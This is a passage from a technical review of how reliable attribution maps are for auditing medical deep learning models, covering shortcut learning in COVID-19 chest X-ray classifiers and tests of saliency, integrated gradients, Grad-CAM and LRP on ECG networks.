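Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Because X-rays of infected patients were scarce, many groups took them from one collection and the X-rays of uninfected people from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. The coronary occlusion study had the same fault, but the differences were between rooms instead of collections.

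DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. Their main model was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that several of the published systems also used. They assembled two datasets. The first was similar to those of the earlier groups, and the second was meant to be fairer because all its X-rays came from one region of Spain. The counts below include side views and other unsuitable images that the team later removed.

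| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from one hospital in the United States |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Networks trained on Dataset I scored highly on held-out X-rays from the same dataset but lost half their predictive performance when tested on Dataset II. If that means half the margin above chance, an AUROC close to 1 would have fallen to about 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also did badly on Dataset I, which the team had not expected.

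DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the fall. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, had the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tested this because the label could have meant different things in the two datasets. Journals probably print X-rays on which the disease is visible, whereas a patient with a positive laboratory test may have clear lungs.

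To see what the networks relied on, the team used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The baselines were X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data, so a pixel's score is its contribution to the difference between the patient's output and the output for a typical negative patient.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections. Others highlighted arrows and notes that appeared only in the images taken from journals. The edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart also scored highly, although radiologists do not routinely use them to look for COVID-19. The map for one positive X-ray was brightest in the bottom corners, and in the map for another only the diaphragm stood out.

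The markers and arrows were easy to interpret, but the diaphragm is part of the patient's body and could in principle show disease. DeGrave and colleagues think the diaphragm reflected how the patient stood and whether the beam entered from the front or back. As support, they averaged all the images in each collection and found visible differences in the markers and border brightness.

### Checking the maps with generated X-rays

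Such a map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. The team therefore trained a CycleGAN, a set of networks that learns to convert images of one kind into another. One generator altered negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and a second did the reverse. Two discriminator networks learned to tell the altered images from real ones, while the generators learned to make this harder. An additional loss penalised any difference between an original X-ray and the same X-ray after it had been converted to the other class and back, which discouraged changes that the generators could not undo.

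The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of COVID-19. They also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. This supports the maps only indirectly, because a CycleGAN learns from the two collections of images and has no access to the classifier. Its changes show how the collections differ, but not which differences the classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues also gave the altered images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class, so the classifiers' main cues must have been among the changes. But the generators made all the changes at once, so this result does not separate the effect of the cloudiness from that of the markers.

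Editing the X-rays by hand did separate them. The team swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in log odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The negative X-ray's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and the positive X-ray's fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. When the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, none lowered the positive X-ray's log odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's more. The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners raised its log odds by 6.57, more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did.

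These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that the network responded to markers and shoulders, but not how often either one decided a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. The networks lost half of their performance at the outside hospitals, and DeGrave and colleagues argue that some of the remainder came from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's position. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure the share directly.

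Other researchers found similar cues in published systems. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps, which often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudiness spread through both lungs that is typical of COVID-19. In one such case, the network had made a correct diagnosis with a probability of 0.938, so neither the answer nor the network's confidence would have prompted anyone to investigate.

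A later benchmark suggests how much the separate collections had inflated the early scores. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from a British national database that contained patients with and without the disease. The average AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on held-back X-rays from the same database, from 0.65 to 0.78 at a Leeds hospital trust that had supplied no training data, and from 0.59 to 0.71 at a hospital in Granada. The scores in Leeds were about as good as those on the held-back X-rays, but none of the scores were close to perfect. Those in Granada may be lower partly because the Spanish data defined a positive case differently.

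According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Alex DeGrave's team audited hundreds of networks because randomness in training can produce different models from the same instructions. Joseph Janizek, who led the work with DeGrave, explained why they needed many images in an account by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. He said that with only a handful of X-rays, a system may appear to behave well, and "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

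### Lining up the heartbeats

Reading many maps one by one is slow, and an auditor can easily remember the ones that fit a theory. Averaging the maps avoids both problems, but it only works if a given position corresponds to the same feature in every recording. In unaligned ECGs, the point half a second into the recording may be an R peak for one patient and a T wave for another.

Wagner and colleagues solved this by averaging beats instead of recordings. They trained a separate network to estimate the probability that each sample in each lead belonged to each of 24 parts of the waveform, such as the R peak or the ST segment. To find the heartbeats, they took the highest R-peak probability among leads V1 to V4 at each moment, and kept peaks with a probability of at least 0.25 that were at least 300 milliseconds apart. They then cut out the section from 300 milliseconds before each R peak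 to 500 milliseconds after it, from both the ECG and its attribution map. At 100 samples per second, this gave 80 samples per lead for each beat. Because every R peak fell at the same position, they could combine beats within a recording and then across patients.

This alignment is exact only at the R peak. In a patient with a long QT interval, the T wave comes later in the window than in other patients, and the average smears it. Wagner and colleagues therefore also averaged by part of the waveform. In each lead, the score of part *m* is

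score(*m*) = Σₜ *a*ₜ*q*ₘ,ₜ ÷ Σₜ *q*ₘ,ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is the attribution at time *t* and *q*ₘ,ₜ is the probability that the sample belongs to part *m*. Suppose that three neighbouring samples have attributions of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 and R-peak probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The R peak's score is then (0.72 + 0.06) ÷ 1 = 0.78. Using probabilities keeps very short parts from disappearing when no sample is a certain match. The division makes the result an average per sample, so a short R peak can outrank a long T wave that has a larger total.

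The ECGs came from PTB-XL, a public German collection of 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. For each diagnosis, the team averaged the 100 recordings in which the network was most confident, reasoning that these most clearly show the patterns it uses. They used saliency maps because the other methods they tried tended to highlight the QRS complex, even in networks trained to measure the P or T wave. They repeated the analysis with two networks, one shallow and one deep.

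The table compares the results with the rules cardiologists use. The S wave is the downward stroke after the R peak, and the PQ segment is the level stretch before the QRS complex. Both infarction labels refer to old infarctions, which leave lasting marks on the ECG, not to a heart attack in progress.

| Diagnosis | Where the attributions were highest | What cardiologists look for |
|---|---|---|
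| Left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened main pumping chamber) | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6 | Height of the R peak in V5 plus depth of the S wave in V1 above 3.5 millivolts |
| Complete left bundle branch block | R peak in V1, with some weight on the P wave, PQ segment and start of the ST segment there | QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide, mostly downward in V1 |
| Old inferior infarction | Q wave in aVL, II, aVF and III | Longer and deeper Q waves in II, III and aVF |
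| Old anterior infarction | Start of the QRS complex to the R peak in V1 and V2 | QRS complex with no R peak in V1 to V3 |

The maps for the two infarctions match the rules best. Those for inferior infarction include aVL, a lead that the rule does not mention, but the limb leads largely duplicate one another, so this reveals little about the network. For hypertrophy, the maps clearly show only half of the rule. The R peak in V5 ranks highest, but apart from some weight in V1, there is little sign that the depth of the S wave matters. For bundle branch block, the maps highlight the right lead, but they also highlight the P wave and PQ segment, which are not part of the usual criteria. Wagner and colleagues speculate that the networks were responding to a smoother start of the QRS complex.

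The shallow and the deep network agreed closely, especially on the infarctions. This makes it less likely that the patterns are an accident of one network's design. The agreement is weaker evidence against a shortcut, because both networks learned from the same recordings and could have learned the same artefact if one was tied to a diagnosis in PTB-XL.

### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, averaged integrated gradients, which can be positive or negative, unlike the saliency maps that Wagner and colleagues averaged. They used a network that other researchers had trained on more than two million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service, and applied it to 600 ECGs from Chinese hospitals: 200 normal, 200 with left bundle branch block, and 200 with atrial fibrillation. In atrial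 fibrillation the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear and the beats become irregular.

In the normal ECGs, the P wave had a strongly negative score for atrial fibrillation, so a visible P wave counted as evidence against the condition, much as it would for a cardiologist. For bundle branch block, the broad QRS complex had positive scores. A cardiologist also looks for a T wave that points the opposite way from the QRS complex. That sign contributed little when present, but a T wave pointing the normal way counted clearly against the diagnosis. For both conditions, lead V1 differed most between normal and abnormal ECGs. This fits clinical practice and, for bundle branch block, the result of Wagner and colleagues.

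R peaks had the highest positive scores in atrial fibrillation, but the meaning of these scores is uncertain. The QRS complex looks much the same with and without this condition, so Bender and colleagues assume that the network used the irregular spacing of the peaks. Their averages cannot confirm this because averaging over beats removes the spacing. They therefore consider their results for bundle branch block more dependable.

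The pattern was similar when the team repeated the analysis on PTB-XL, which has different patients and older equipment. This is good evidence that the network's use of P and T waves is general, but it does not rule out shortcuts learned from the training data, because an audit can only reveal reliance on artefacts that are present in the recordings it uses. For example, if the Brazilian service had used a particular machine mostly for one group of patients, the network might have learned to detect that machine's noise, which ECGs from China and Germany would not contain.

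### What disappears in the average

Averaged maps emphasise features that are synchronised with the heartbeat and occur in most patients. Many artefacts meet neither condition. Mains hum, for example, has its own frequency, so it falls at a different phase in every beat. If a network relied on it, the scores would spread over the whole beat and raise the average everywhere without creating a noticeable peak. If the scores are signed, positive and negative values could also cancel out.

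The window adds to the problem. At 60 beats a minute, R peaks are 1,000 milliseconds apart, so an 800-millisecond window leaves out a fifth of the recording. The missing part is the quiet stretch between heartbeats, which is the best place to look for equipment noise, so an auditor who suspects noise should also total the scores outside the windows. This takes little extra work. Above 75 beats a minute, neighbouring windows overlap and nothing is lost.

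Averaging also obscures rare shortcuts. If five of 100 recordings contain a pacemaker spike and the network relies on it in those five, a mean shrinks the spike's score to a twentieth and a median removes it. Selecting the most confident cases could make a shortcut easier or harder to detect. A strong shortcut would push its recordings into the top 100, but one that only tips doubtful cases over the threshold would be absent. Wagner and colleagues also point out that their averages cannot reveal features that vary from beat to beat, such as changes in heart rate, even if the network uses them.

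For these reasons, individual maps remain necessary. Bender and colleagues found patterns in theirs that were not visible in the class averages. In recordings with a drifting baseline or bursts of noise, the scores fell mainly on the disturbance. In one ECG with atrial fibrillation, they clustered around an artefact in lead V1, and the network gave the condition a probability of only 0.008. Several other missed cases looked similar. In another recording, the network made the correct diagnosis with a probability of 0.904, although the scores again fell mainly on an artefact.

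Bender and colleagues conclude that noise draws the network away from the relevant features. They may be right, but the attribution method alone could produce part of this pattern. They used a flat line at zero as the baseline, so integrated gradients multiplied each average gradient by the voltage. A large drift therefore gets large scores even where the network is no more sensitive than elsewhere. Removing the drift and running the network again would distinguish the two explanations. The finding shows an artefact that may disrupt a prediction. This differs from a shortcut in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that the noise correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, and it calls for a different remedy.

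### When the map points to the right place

An auditor has good reason to be suspicious if a map highlights a marker in the corner of an X-ray. But a map that highlights the expected ECG wave does not by itself show that the model is sound. Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, treat such maps as a sign of soundness in a network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes. Using Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, they attributed 61.4% of the importance to the QRS complex, 19.7% to the P wave, 14.2% to the T wave and 4.7% to the rest. They read this as close agreement with how cardiologists interpret an ECG.

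The percentages are hard to interpret. The network's main input is a window of 187 samples centred on the R peak, which ends about 260 milliseconds after the peak. By the study's figures, the QT interval lasts 360 to 440 milliseconds from the start of the QRS complex, so the T wave would normally end after the window does. This could explain part of the T wave's low share. The network also receives four measurements of the intervals between beats through a separate input. The four shares add up to 100%, so they leave out any contribution from those measurements. The shares also come only from beats that the network classified correctly.

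Fatima and colleagues provide some evidence that the map is faithful to the network. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the signal lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random deletion. But even a faithful map would show only that the network relies on the QRS complex, not which property of the complex it relies on, and some of those properties come from the ECG machine.

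ECG machines let staff choose a filter. A common setting removes frequencies above about 40 hertz to suppress muscle noise, and a wider one keeps frequencies up to 150 hertz. The QRS complex contains the fastest changes in the heartbeat, so the narrower filter alters it most. As a rough illustration, treat each wave as a bell-shaped pulse with standard deviation *w*, and the filter as a bell-shaped blur with standard deviation *s*. Filtering multiplies the height of the pulse by

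*w* ÷ √(*w*² + *s*²).

With a cut-off at 40 hertz, *s* is about 3.3 milliseconds, and at 150 hertz it is about 0.9. An R peak with *w* = 10 milliseconds is 4.7% lower at 40 hertz than at 150, whereas a T wave with *w* = 40 milliseconds is only 0.3% lower. Patients' R peaks differ from one another by much more than 4.7%, so height alone would be a poor clue to the setting. But the filter also rounds the corners of the complex in every beat and every lead, and small learned filters are well suited to detecting this change.

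Suppose a hospital uses the narrow setting on the ward where most of its infarction patients lie, and the wide one in its outpatient clinic. A network could learn to recognise the rounded QRS complex that the ward's machines produce. Its attribution maps would highlight the QRS complex, where the traces differ. Averaging the maps over many patients would make them even more convincing, because the effect recurs at the same point in every beat while random scores cancel out. An auditor would see the pattern that Fatima and colleagues describe and have no reason to object.

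This shortcut is unlikely in their own study because all the recordings come from one Boston laboratory. The researchers also tested the network's robustness by adding drift, motion artefacts and mains interference to test recordings, which reduced its accuracy only slightly. But a network that had learned to associate a filter setting with a diagnosis could easily pass this test. To detect such a shortcut, an auditor would have to refilter the same ECGs and see whether the predictions changed.

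The argument so far is theoretical, but Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a closely related assumption on real predictions. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on X-rays from one American hospital. They then applied both to X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, making 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about findings such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. For each decision they calculated how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

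enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers.

A value of 1 means the attribution is as dense in the chest as elsewhere. If a sensible location indicated sound reasoning, correct findings should have higher enrichment than false alarms. For DenseNet-121, the median Grad-CAM enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct findings and false alarms. The next table gives each measure's AUROC for separating correct findings from false alarms.

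| Measure | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, DenseNet-121 | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, vision transformer | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Network's own confidence, DenseNet-121 | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

A well-placed map from DenseNet-121 carried clear information only in Hanoi, and even there it was less informative than the network's own confidence. That result came largely from the mix of findings at each hospital. Within single findings, enrichment beat chance in only three of 20 combinations of finding and hospital. After Chapagai and colleagues allowed for confidence, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A rule for trusting maps developed at the training hospital therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi.

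The experiment is limited as evidence about shortcuts because it sorted predictions into right and wrong, and a prediction that relies on a shortcut is often right. The chest is also a large area, so comparing the maps with the diseased spot might have been more informative. But the maps did poorly on that comparison too. On findings that radiologists had also marked, the peak of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

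Some developers crop X-rays to the lungs before training so that the attribution scores fall in a sensible place. The scores must then fall there whatever the network has learned, so their location loses most of its value as a check. Harkness and colleagues tried cropping with their three best designs. The strongest design had an AUROC in Leeds of 0.77 with cropping and 0.78 without, so it evidently did not need the markers and corners. Cropping did not remove the other faults they had found. A transformer trained on cropped images still detected 75% of the infected men but only 62% of the infected women.

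## How reliable attribution maps are for ECG models

An attribution map can misrepresent what the network relies on. If most of the attribution falls on the QRS complex, the network may depend on that complex, or the attribution method may favour large waves regardless of what the network uses. Researchers cannot check the map directly, because they do not know in advance what a trained network relies on. They therefore use indirect tests, each of which checks for a property that a faithful map should have.

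Arends and colleagues applied four such tests to ECG networks, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. They trained ten networks, with different random starting weights, for each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation, left ventricular hypertrophy and both bundle branch blocks. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then used 12 attribution methods to make more than 1.5 million maps of the 90 networks' predictions. Because maps take far more computing than predictions, they kept the test set small, at 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. Only 37 of those ECGs had low QRS voltage, the rarest diagnosis, so the results for single diagnoses are less certain than the size of the study suggests.

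Each input was a median beat. The ECG machine's software lines up the heartbeats in a ten-second recording and computes one representative beat with less noise. This gives all the maps the same layout but, like averaging the maps, it removes information about the spacing between beats and most mains hum. The results therefore apply to networks that take clean heartbeats as input, and maps of raw recordings could be more or less reliable.

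### Agreement between methods

If several methods produce the same map, a finding does not depend on which method the researcher chose. Arends and colleagues smoothed the maps and calculated the correlation between each pair across all time points and leads. A correlation of 1 means two maps rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The methods fell into loose groups according to what they measure. GradientSHAP and a version of integrated gradients with added noise had a correlation of 0.96, but correlations between methods from different groups were all low. Correlations among methods that use activations were mostly below 0.10. Even guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of only 0.37, although Guided Grad-CAM is the guided backpropagation map multiplied by a Grad-CAM map.

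Arends and colleagues seem right to treat these figures as a description of the methods rather than a measure of faithfulness. High agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because two methods with nearly the same formula will share the same faults, and low agreement does not prove that a method is wrong.

### Agreement between retrained networks

The second test compares maps from networks with the same design and training data but different starting weights. If a map shows how to recognise a diagnosis from an ECG, each network should produce a similar one. For most methods, the average correlation between maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. At 0.5, one map accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest average, 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, 0.82. Even for normal sinus rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the beat, the average over all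 methods was 0.57.

This may reflect real differences in how the retrained networks use their inputs, rather than errors in the explanations. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can give every input the same label and still have different gradients almost everywhere. In its experiments on credit data, networks of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. A faithful method should likewise produce different maps for two ECG networks that draw the same information from different limb leads.

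Arends and colleagues acknowledge that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid internal representations. They also appeal to a principle from the work on integrated gradients that networks computing the same function should get the same map. But that principle concerns networks with identical outputs for every possible input, and the ten networks Arends and colleagues compared were only similar in accuracy.

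High agreement is also hard to interpret. A method that coloured each point by its voltage, without using the network, would score a perfect 1, because every network receives the same ECG.

The test matters most to researchers looking for new signs of disease, since a sign that vanishes when they retrain the network is probably not a general one. An auditor usually needs to know what one finished network does, but if the developer retrains it, the old maps may no longer apply. Findings from whole datasets may be more durable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a study of image networks, found that its correlations between image regions, calculated over many images, stayed largely stable across random seeds, although individual maps can vary.

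### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests explanation methods by replacing a network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. If a method still produces much the same map, the map must come largely from the recording or the network's design. By contrast, the gradient of *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a gradient map of this function changes with the weights. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the test showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to the weights of image networks. The review also describes a companion test, which trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks that its maps differ from the original network's.

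Arends and colleagues took one network trained to detect atrial fibrillation and randomised it layer by layer, from output to input. For all 12 attribution methods, the correlation between the new and original maps fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's AUROC. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. Saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even with every layer randomised, so their maps do not depend entirely on what the network has learned.

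For saliency, discarding the gradients' signs may explain part of this. In a random network the signs are arbitrary, so the gradients tend to cancel in a correlation, but their sizes can still follow the network's layout. For example, they can be smaller near the ends of the recording, which fewer filters cover. Whatever the cause, a pattern that survives randomisation will also appear in every retrained copy. Some of SmoothGrad's 0.82 in the retraining test may therefore come from the network's design and the recording rather than from consistent reasoning.

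The choice of task can also affect the result. If a picture has only one object, maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise each. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and produced maps that looked different from those of a random network, so this test gave no reason to prefer either method. A median beat resembles a picture with one object because the QRS complex contains most of the signal. The ECG result may therefore make the three methods look somewhat worse than they are.

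Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared maps with the paths that calculations take through image networks. After randomisation, the paths were as different as those of unrelated random networks, while the maps kept some of their structure. Images with similar maps also did not necessarily involve similar calculations. Reducing a network's calculations to one score per point evidently loses much of the information about them.

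### Perturbing the highest-scoring points

The fourth test changes the points that a map ranks highest and measures how much worse the network performs. According to *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which applies the test to networks for brain recordings, a map passes if changing these points worsens performance more than changing the same number of randomly chosen points.

Arends and colleagues replaced each removed point with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little random noise, because setting every removed point to zero could leave a gap whose shape reveals the diagnosis. They changed the top 1% of points, ran the network again, and repeated this until they had changed 30% of the input.

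| Method that ranked the points | AUROC after changing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks lost all their diagnostic ability when the 30% of points that SmoothGrad scored highest were removed, but very little when Grad-CAM's top 30% were removed. This is serious evidence against using Grad-CAM to find which parts of an ECG such a network needs. Grad-CAM probably failed partly because it doesn't score each lead separately, so many of the removed points may have been in leads that the network hardly used.

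The test also suits SmoothGrad unusually well. An ECG is smooth over a few milliseconds, so a value estimated from its neighbours is close to the original, and the main disturbance is probably the added noise. SmoothGrad measures how strongly the output responds to small changes near the recording, so it and the test measure almost the same thing. The drop to 0.50 shows that small disturbances at the points SmoothGrad highlights can ruin a prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the diagnosis normally depends on those points.

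Scores from perturbation tests also depend on the network's confidence. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compared a network that received ECGs as colour images with one that received the same ECGs in monochrome. With guided backpropagation, the median faithfulness score was 0.698 for beats that the colour network correctly flagged and −0.092 for those it missed. Across methods, the rank correlation between faithfulness and predicted probability was 0.91 to 0.96. The colour network's maps appeared more faithful overall, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly. A network that detects more cases can thus seem to have better explanations. This makes scores from different studies hard to compare, but it does not undermine the ranking by Arends and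 colleagues, who tested all the methods on the same networks.

### Networks that measure a single wave

Wagner and colleagues gave networks tasks that depend on a known part of the ECG, so they knew what the attribution maps should highlight. They trained two network designs to measure the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in each of the twelve leads, for six experiments in total. If a network is measuring the P wave in lead V1, the map should highlight the P wave in V1.

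To check the lead, they first condensed the attributions *a*ᵢ,ₜ in each lead *i* into one number:

‖*a*ᵢ‖ = √(Σₜ *a*ᵢ,ₜ²).

The spatial specificity of a map for target lead *l* is that lead's share of the total over all twelve leads:

*s*ₗ = ‖*a*ₗ‖ ÷ Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ‖.

A map has a specificity of 1 if all its attribution falls on the target lead, and 1/12, or about 0.08, if the attribution is spread equally across all leads. To test the timing, the team aligned the beats by their R peaks, combined the leads, and checked whether the highest attribution fell on the wave the network was measuring.

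Saliency was the only one of four methods to pass the timing check in all six experiments. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM favoured the R peak whatever the task. However, according to a figure caption in the same paper, all four methods favoured the QRS complex, so saliency's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the main text. LRP and integrated gradients were the most specific in the chest leads, and saliency was the most specific in the limb leads. Saliency also varied less from one recording to the next.

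Even in this test, it is not certain where the attribution should fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that a network might use the R peak to find its place in the heartbeat before measuring another wave, in which case weight on the R peak would be correct. Because the limb leads carry overlapping information, a network can also measure a wave from a lead other than the target. Still, the correct region is much narrower than it is for a diagnosis, so three methods that all shift weight to the R peak deserve suspicion.

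### Why tall waves get high scores

The drift comes from multiplying the gradient by the voltage or by its distance from the baseline. With a zero baseline and equal gradients, an R peak of 1.4 millivolts gets 14 times the score of an ST segment raised by 0.1 millivolts.

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, measured the effect with 13 methods on networks trained on PTB-XL. They studied ischaemia, left and right bundle branch block, and atrioventricular block, in which signals pass from the upper to the lower chambers too slowly or not at all. With cardiologists' help, they marked the region that doctors should inspect for each condition according to guidelines. They calculated how much of the positive attribution fell inside that region, averaged over many beats.

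Attribution size closely followed voltage size for integrated gradients (mean rank correlation 0.69) but hardly did so for the plain gradient (0.07). LRP with the ε-rule did very well on right bundle branch block, where the relevant region is the tall QRS complex, and very badly on ischaemia, where it is the low ST segment.

| Method | Right bundle branch block: share in QRS complex | Ischaemia: share in ST segment |
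|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 31.9% | 38.1% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 97.0% | 4.6% |
| LRP, ε-rule, with sign instead of voltage | 87.0% | 63.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 96.2% | 29.0% |
| Plain gradient | 68.1% | 32.8% |

The third row uses a variant called SIGN, which replaces the voltage in the calculation with +1 or −1. This change raised the share in the ST segment from 4.6% to 63.8% for the same network and recordings. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random scores on at least one condition. The plain gradient, which Wagner and colleagues had preferred, was one of the nine because it did worse than random on ischaemia.

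Gumpfer and colleagues stress that they measured agreement with guidelines, not faithfulness. The ischaemia network might have relied on the R peak, in which case the ordinary LRP map would be more faithful. But the difference between the two LRP maps shows that the choice of formula can strongly affect whether a network appears to use the ST segment. An auditor who checked a method only on bundle branch block would not discover this. The same bias can hide a network's reliance on equipment noise between heartbeats.

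### Why the rankings conflict

Arends and colleagues found Grad-CAM weak, but four years earlier Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) had ranked it first of 11 methods in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*. They used eight-second recordings from a single lead, some of which contained premature heartbeats, and compared the methods on three measures. The localisation score compared the *n* points in the abnormal beats with the *n* highest-scoring points on the map, dividing the number of points in both sets by the number in at least one. The "pointing game" measured the share of maps whose highest point fell in an abnormal beat. The degradation score compared the effect of erasing the most important parts first with that of erasing the least important first.

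Grad-CAM had a clear lead only on localisation, scoring 0.48 against 0.22 for integrated gradients. The target was the whole beat, including the flat stretches on either side of the waves, which favours broad, blurred maps over those that mark only the few decisive points. The measure could even penalise a correct map. A premature beat comes too early, so a network may well use the previous beat, which lies outside the target, to assess the timing.

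On degradation, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients scored almost the same, at 0.888 and 0.885, while saliency scored only 0.346. Suh and colleagues erased blocks of 16 samples, or 64 milliseconds, by replacing each block with its average, which removes a narrow wave entirely. Arends and colleagues instead disturbed individual points in eight leads. Coarse maps are at less of a disadvantage when the test removes coarse blocks from a single lead. Saliency measures the response to tiny changes, so it is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a whole wave.

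When methods are judged by their agreement with experts, again a different method comes out best. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to mark the important segments in 20 ECGs. Of four methods, integrated gradients matched the marks best, with a Dice score of 0.47. This score is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two marked areas, so 1 would be a perfect match. The team chose the settings that gave the best overlap on those same 20 cases, so the result is optimistic. Projecting the attributions onto a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's electrical path raised the score to 0.56. With this projection, the match was better in cases where the experts and the network disagreed on the diagnosis (0.57) than where they agreed (0.50). With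 so few cases the difference may be due to chance, but a map can look right even when the prediction is wrong.

| What the test rewards | Ranked highest | Ranked low |
|---|---|---|
| Small disturbances at the marked points ruin the prediction | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
| Most weight on the wave that the network measures | Saliency | Integrated gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM |
| Covering whole abnormal beats, and erasing blocks | Grad-CAM | LRP, LIME, KernelSHAP |
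| Weight in the guideline region, even for the worst condition | LRP with SIGN | LRP with the plain ε-rule |
| Overlap with experts' marks | Integrated gradients | The three other methods tested |

Only the first of these tests, and part of the third, measures how the network responds when the recording changes. The others compare the map with where people expect the evidence to be. Even definitions based on the network alone may not be equivalent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not, including completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies regardless of what it highlights.

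No attribution method is best overall, so it makes sense for an auditor to compare methods on a test that resembles the suspected fault. If the fault is a hum running through the recording, the test should show whether a method responds to low voltages and distinguishes between leads. How well it outlines premature beats is irrelevant in that case. The test is more convincing if the auditor already knows the correct answer, as with a deliberately planted shortcut.

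### What clinicians made of the maps

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) asked three clinicians to rate saliency maps for 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The clinicians first estimated the likelihood of a blocked coronary artery from the ECG alone, then saw a map from a network trained to detect the blockage. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the maps 0.96 on average for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. Their confidence in the network's predictions was higher, at 1.71, so it probably didn't come from the maps alone. The network's AUROC was 0.872, about the same as the clinicians' 0.855.

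The clinicians also noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads showed obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the network's filters combine the twelve leads. It could also come from the overlap between limb leads, or the network may actually rely on something in those two leads. An auditor could not tell from the ratings which explanation is correct.

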